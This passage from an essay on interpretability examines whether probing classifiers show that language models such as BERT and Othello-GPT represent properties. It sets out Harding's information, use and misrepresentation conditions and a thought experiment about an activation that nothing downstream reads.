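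Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference from the resemblance in the last premise. A linear classifier can combine any differences that separate the conditions, whether or not the brain does the same. In one study, a classifier could tell the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65 percent accuracy from scans of V5. Yet V5 specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is the one specialised for motion.

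Some of this problem comes from brain scanners, which average over many thousands of cells. A probe on a language model reads the same activations as the next layer, so that part of the criticism does not apply to language models, but the point about classifiers does, as the networks trained on past-tense sentences show. A classifier can also succeed even when the brain stores the information in a different form. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from features of their decimal representation.

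Linking decoding to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues consider a simple correlation too weak. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and classifiers could decode the type of shape from both early visual areas and a later area that processes objects. When the person answered wrongly, decoding failed only in the later area. This suggests that the later area guides the answer, but the information in an area can correlate with what the brain uses without being used itself. Ritchie and colleagues prefer evidence that the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model. For instance, people should respond faster to objects whose patterns lie further from the boundary between two categories, and two studies found that they do. Researchers studying artificial networks can go further, because they can edit any activation and run the same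 input again.

### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding applies the philosophers' notion of representation to language models and proposes three conditions. Activations represent a property if:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

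A successful probe is enough to meet the condition on information. For use, Harding asks for an intervention that makes the network do worse, makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Removing one direction can fail the second requirement, as Jiang's new probes showed, and repeated removal can fail the third, as Kumar and colleagues proved. Harding also points out that repeated removal tries to erase the property completely, although a small reduction in information would be enough for the test and would probably disturb less.

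When "waves" is hidden in the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave". One hypothesis is that it relies on "man" being singular. An experimenter removes the information about number, and BERT loses its preference for "waves". But BERT could also lose this preference if the removal scrambled its information about which noun is the subject. Training a probe for sentence structure before and after the removal would test whether it did.

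The condition on misrepresentation is meant to explain mistakes. In another of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A representation that could never be wrong could not explain such an error. To test the suspicion, the researcher would edit the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping other properties the same. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

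Other writers accept part of this account. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also requires accuracy and use, but adds coherence and uniformity, and considers a separate condition on misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that condition too, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's conditions depend on the task, which makes claims about what a model represents much less general. On Harding's account, BERT might represent phrase boundaries for one task and not for another, with exactly the same activations.

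This dependence has a drawback, but it also fits the evidence. The tense information in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues studied came largely from word vectors, which an earlier training process had built from data on which words appear near each other. Tense may well have been useful in that earlier training, though it was useless for the later task. A single answer to whether the network represents tense would hide this difference.

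### A spare activation

A thought experiment shows how the two views of representation differ. Suppose someone adds an activation to a middle layer of a language model, and a separate program that labels parts of speech sets it to 1 when the current word is a verb and to 0 otherwise. Every weight leading out of this activation is zero, so it doesn't affect any later computation.

A linear probe on this layer can now identify verbs as accurately as the labelling program does. It will pass a control task, work on new words and transfer to any kind of text that the program can handle. Yet the model's output for every input is the same as before, and deleting the activation does not change it.

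Now suppose someone makes one of the outgoing weights nonzero, so that the model's output depends on whether the word is a verb. The vectors at this layer and their labels stay the same, so every probe trained on them must get the same score in both models, although only one model uses the activation. Improving the probe or its data could not reveal this difference, because the models differ only after this layer.

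If carrying information is enough for representing, the model represents verbs in both cases. This view has a long history in philosophy, where standard examples are smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects the view to probes, with Othello-GPT as its case study, and concludes that on this view nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But the view makes error hard to explain. In Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, which would make misrepresentation impossible. A looser, statistical sense allows errors, but it also counts the spare activation as a representation.

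A map in a closed drawer still represents a city, as someone who holds this view could point out. But people draw maps to be read, and this one could still guide anyone who opened the drawer. No part of the model has ever read the spare activation, and training did not produce it for any purpose. The comparison does show that requiring use on every occasion would be too strict. Harding discusses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that avoids this by tying representation to the tasks a system has learned or been selected to perform. A network could then represent a property that makes no difference to its output on a particular input, as long as it uses the property in performing the task.

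The choice between these views changes what the experiments support:

| Finding | If carrying information is enough | If use is also required |
|---|---|---|
| Tense in networks trained only on past-tense pairs | Represented | Not shown, since the study did not change the activations |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer | Represented | Evidence against, for predicting words and for information in linear form |
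| The 12 parts of speech in BERT's last layer | Represented | Supported for predicting words, though correlated features may explain part of the effect |
| Parity in Jiang's transformer | Represented | Supported, since probe directions matter far more than random ones |
| The board in Othello-GPT | Represented | Well supported by the edits |
| Verbs in the spare activation | Represented | Not represented |

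If representing something only requires carrying information about it, a probe alone is enough for every row of the table, subject to the usual doubts about confounds. If the network must also use the information, a probe's score can't establish any row, and the rows that are supported depend on experiments that changed the activations. Explanations of behaviour require evidence of use whichever view of representation is right. Saying that BERT predicted "waves" because it represented "man" as singular implies that its prediction would have been different if it hadn't.
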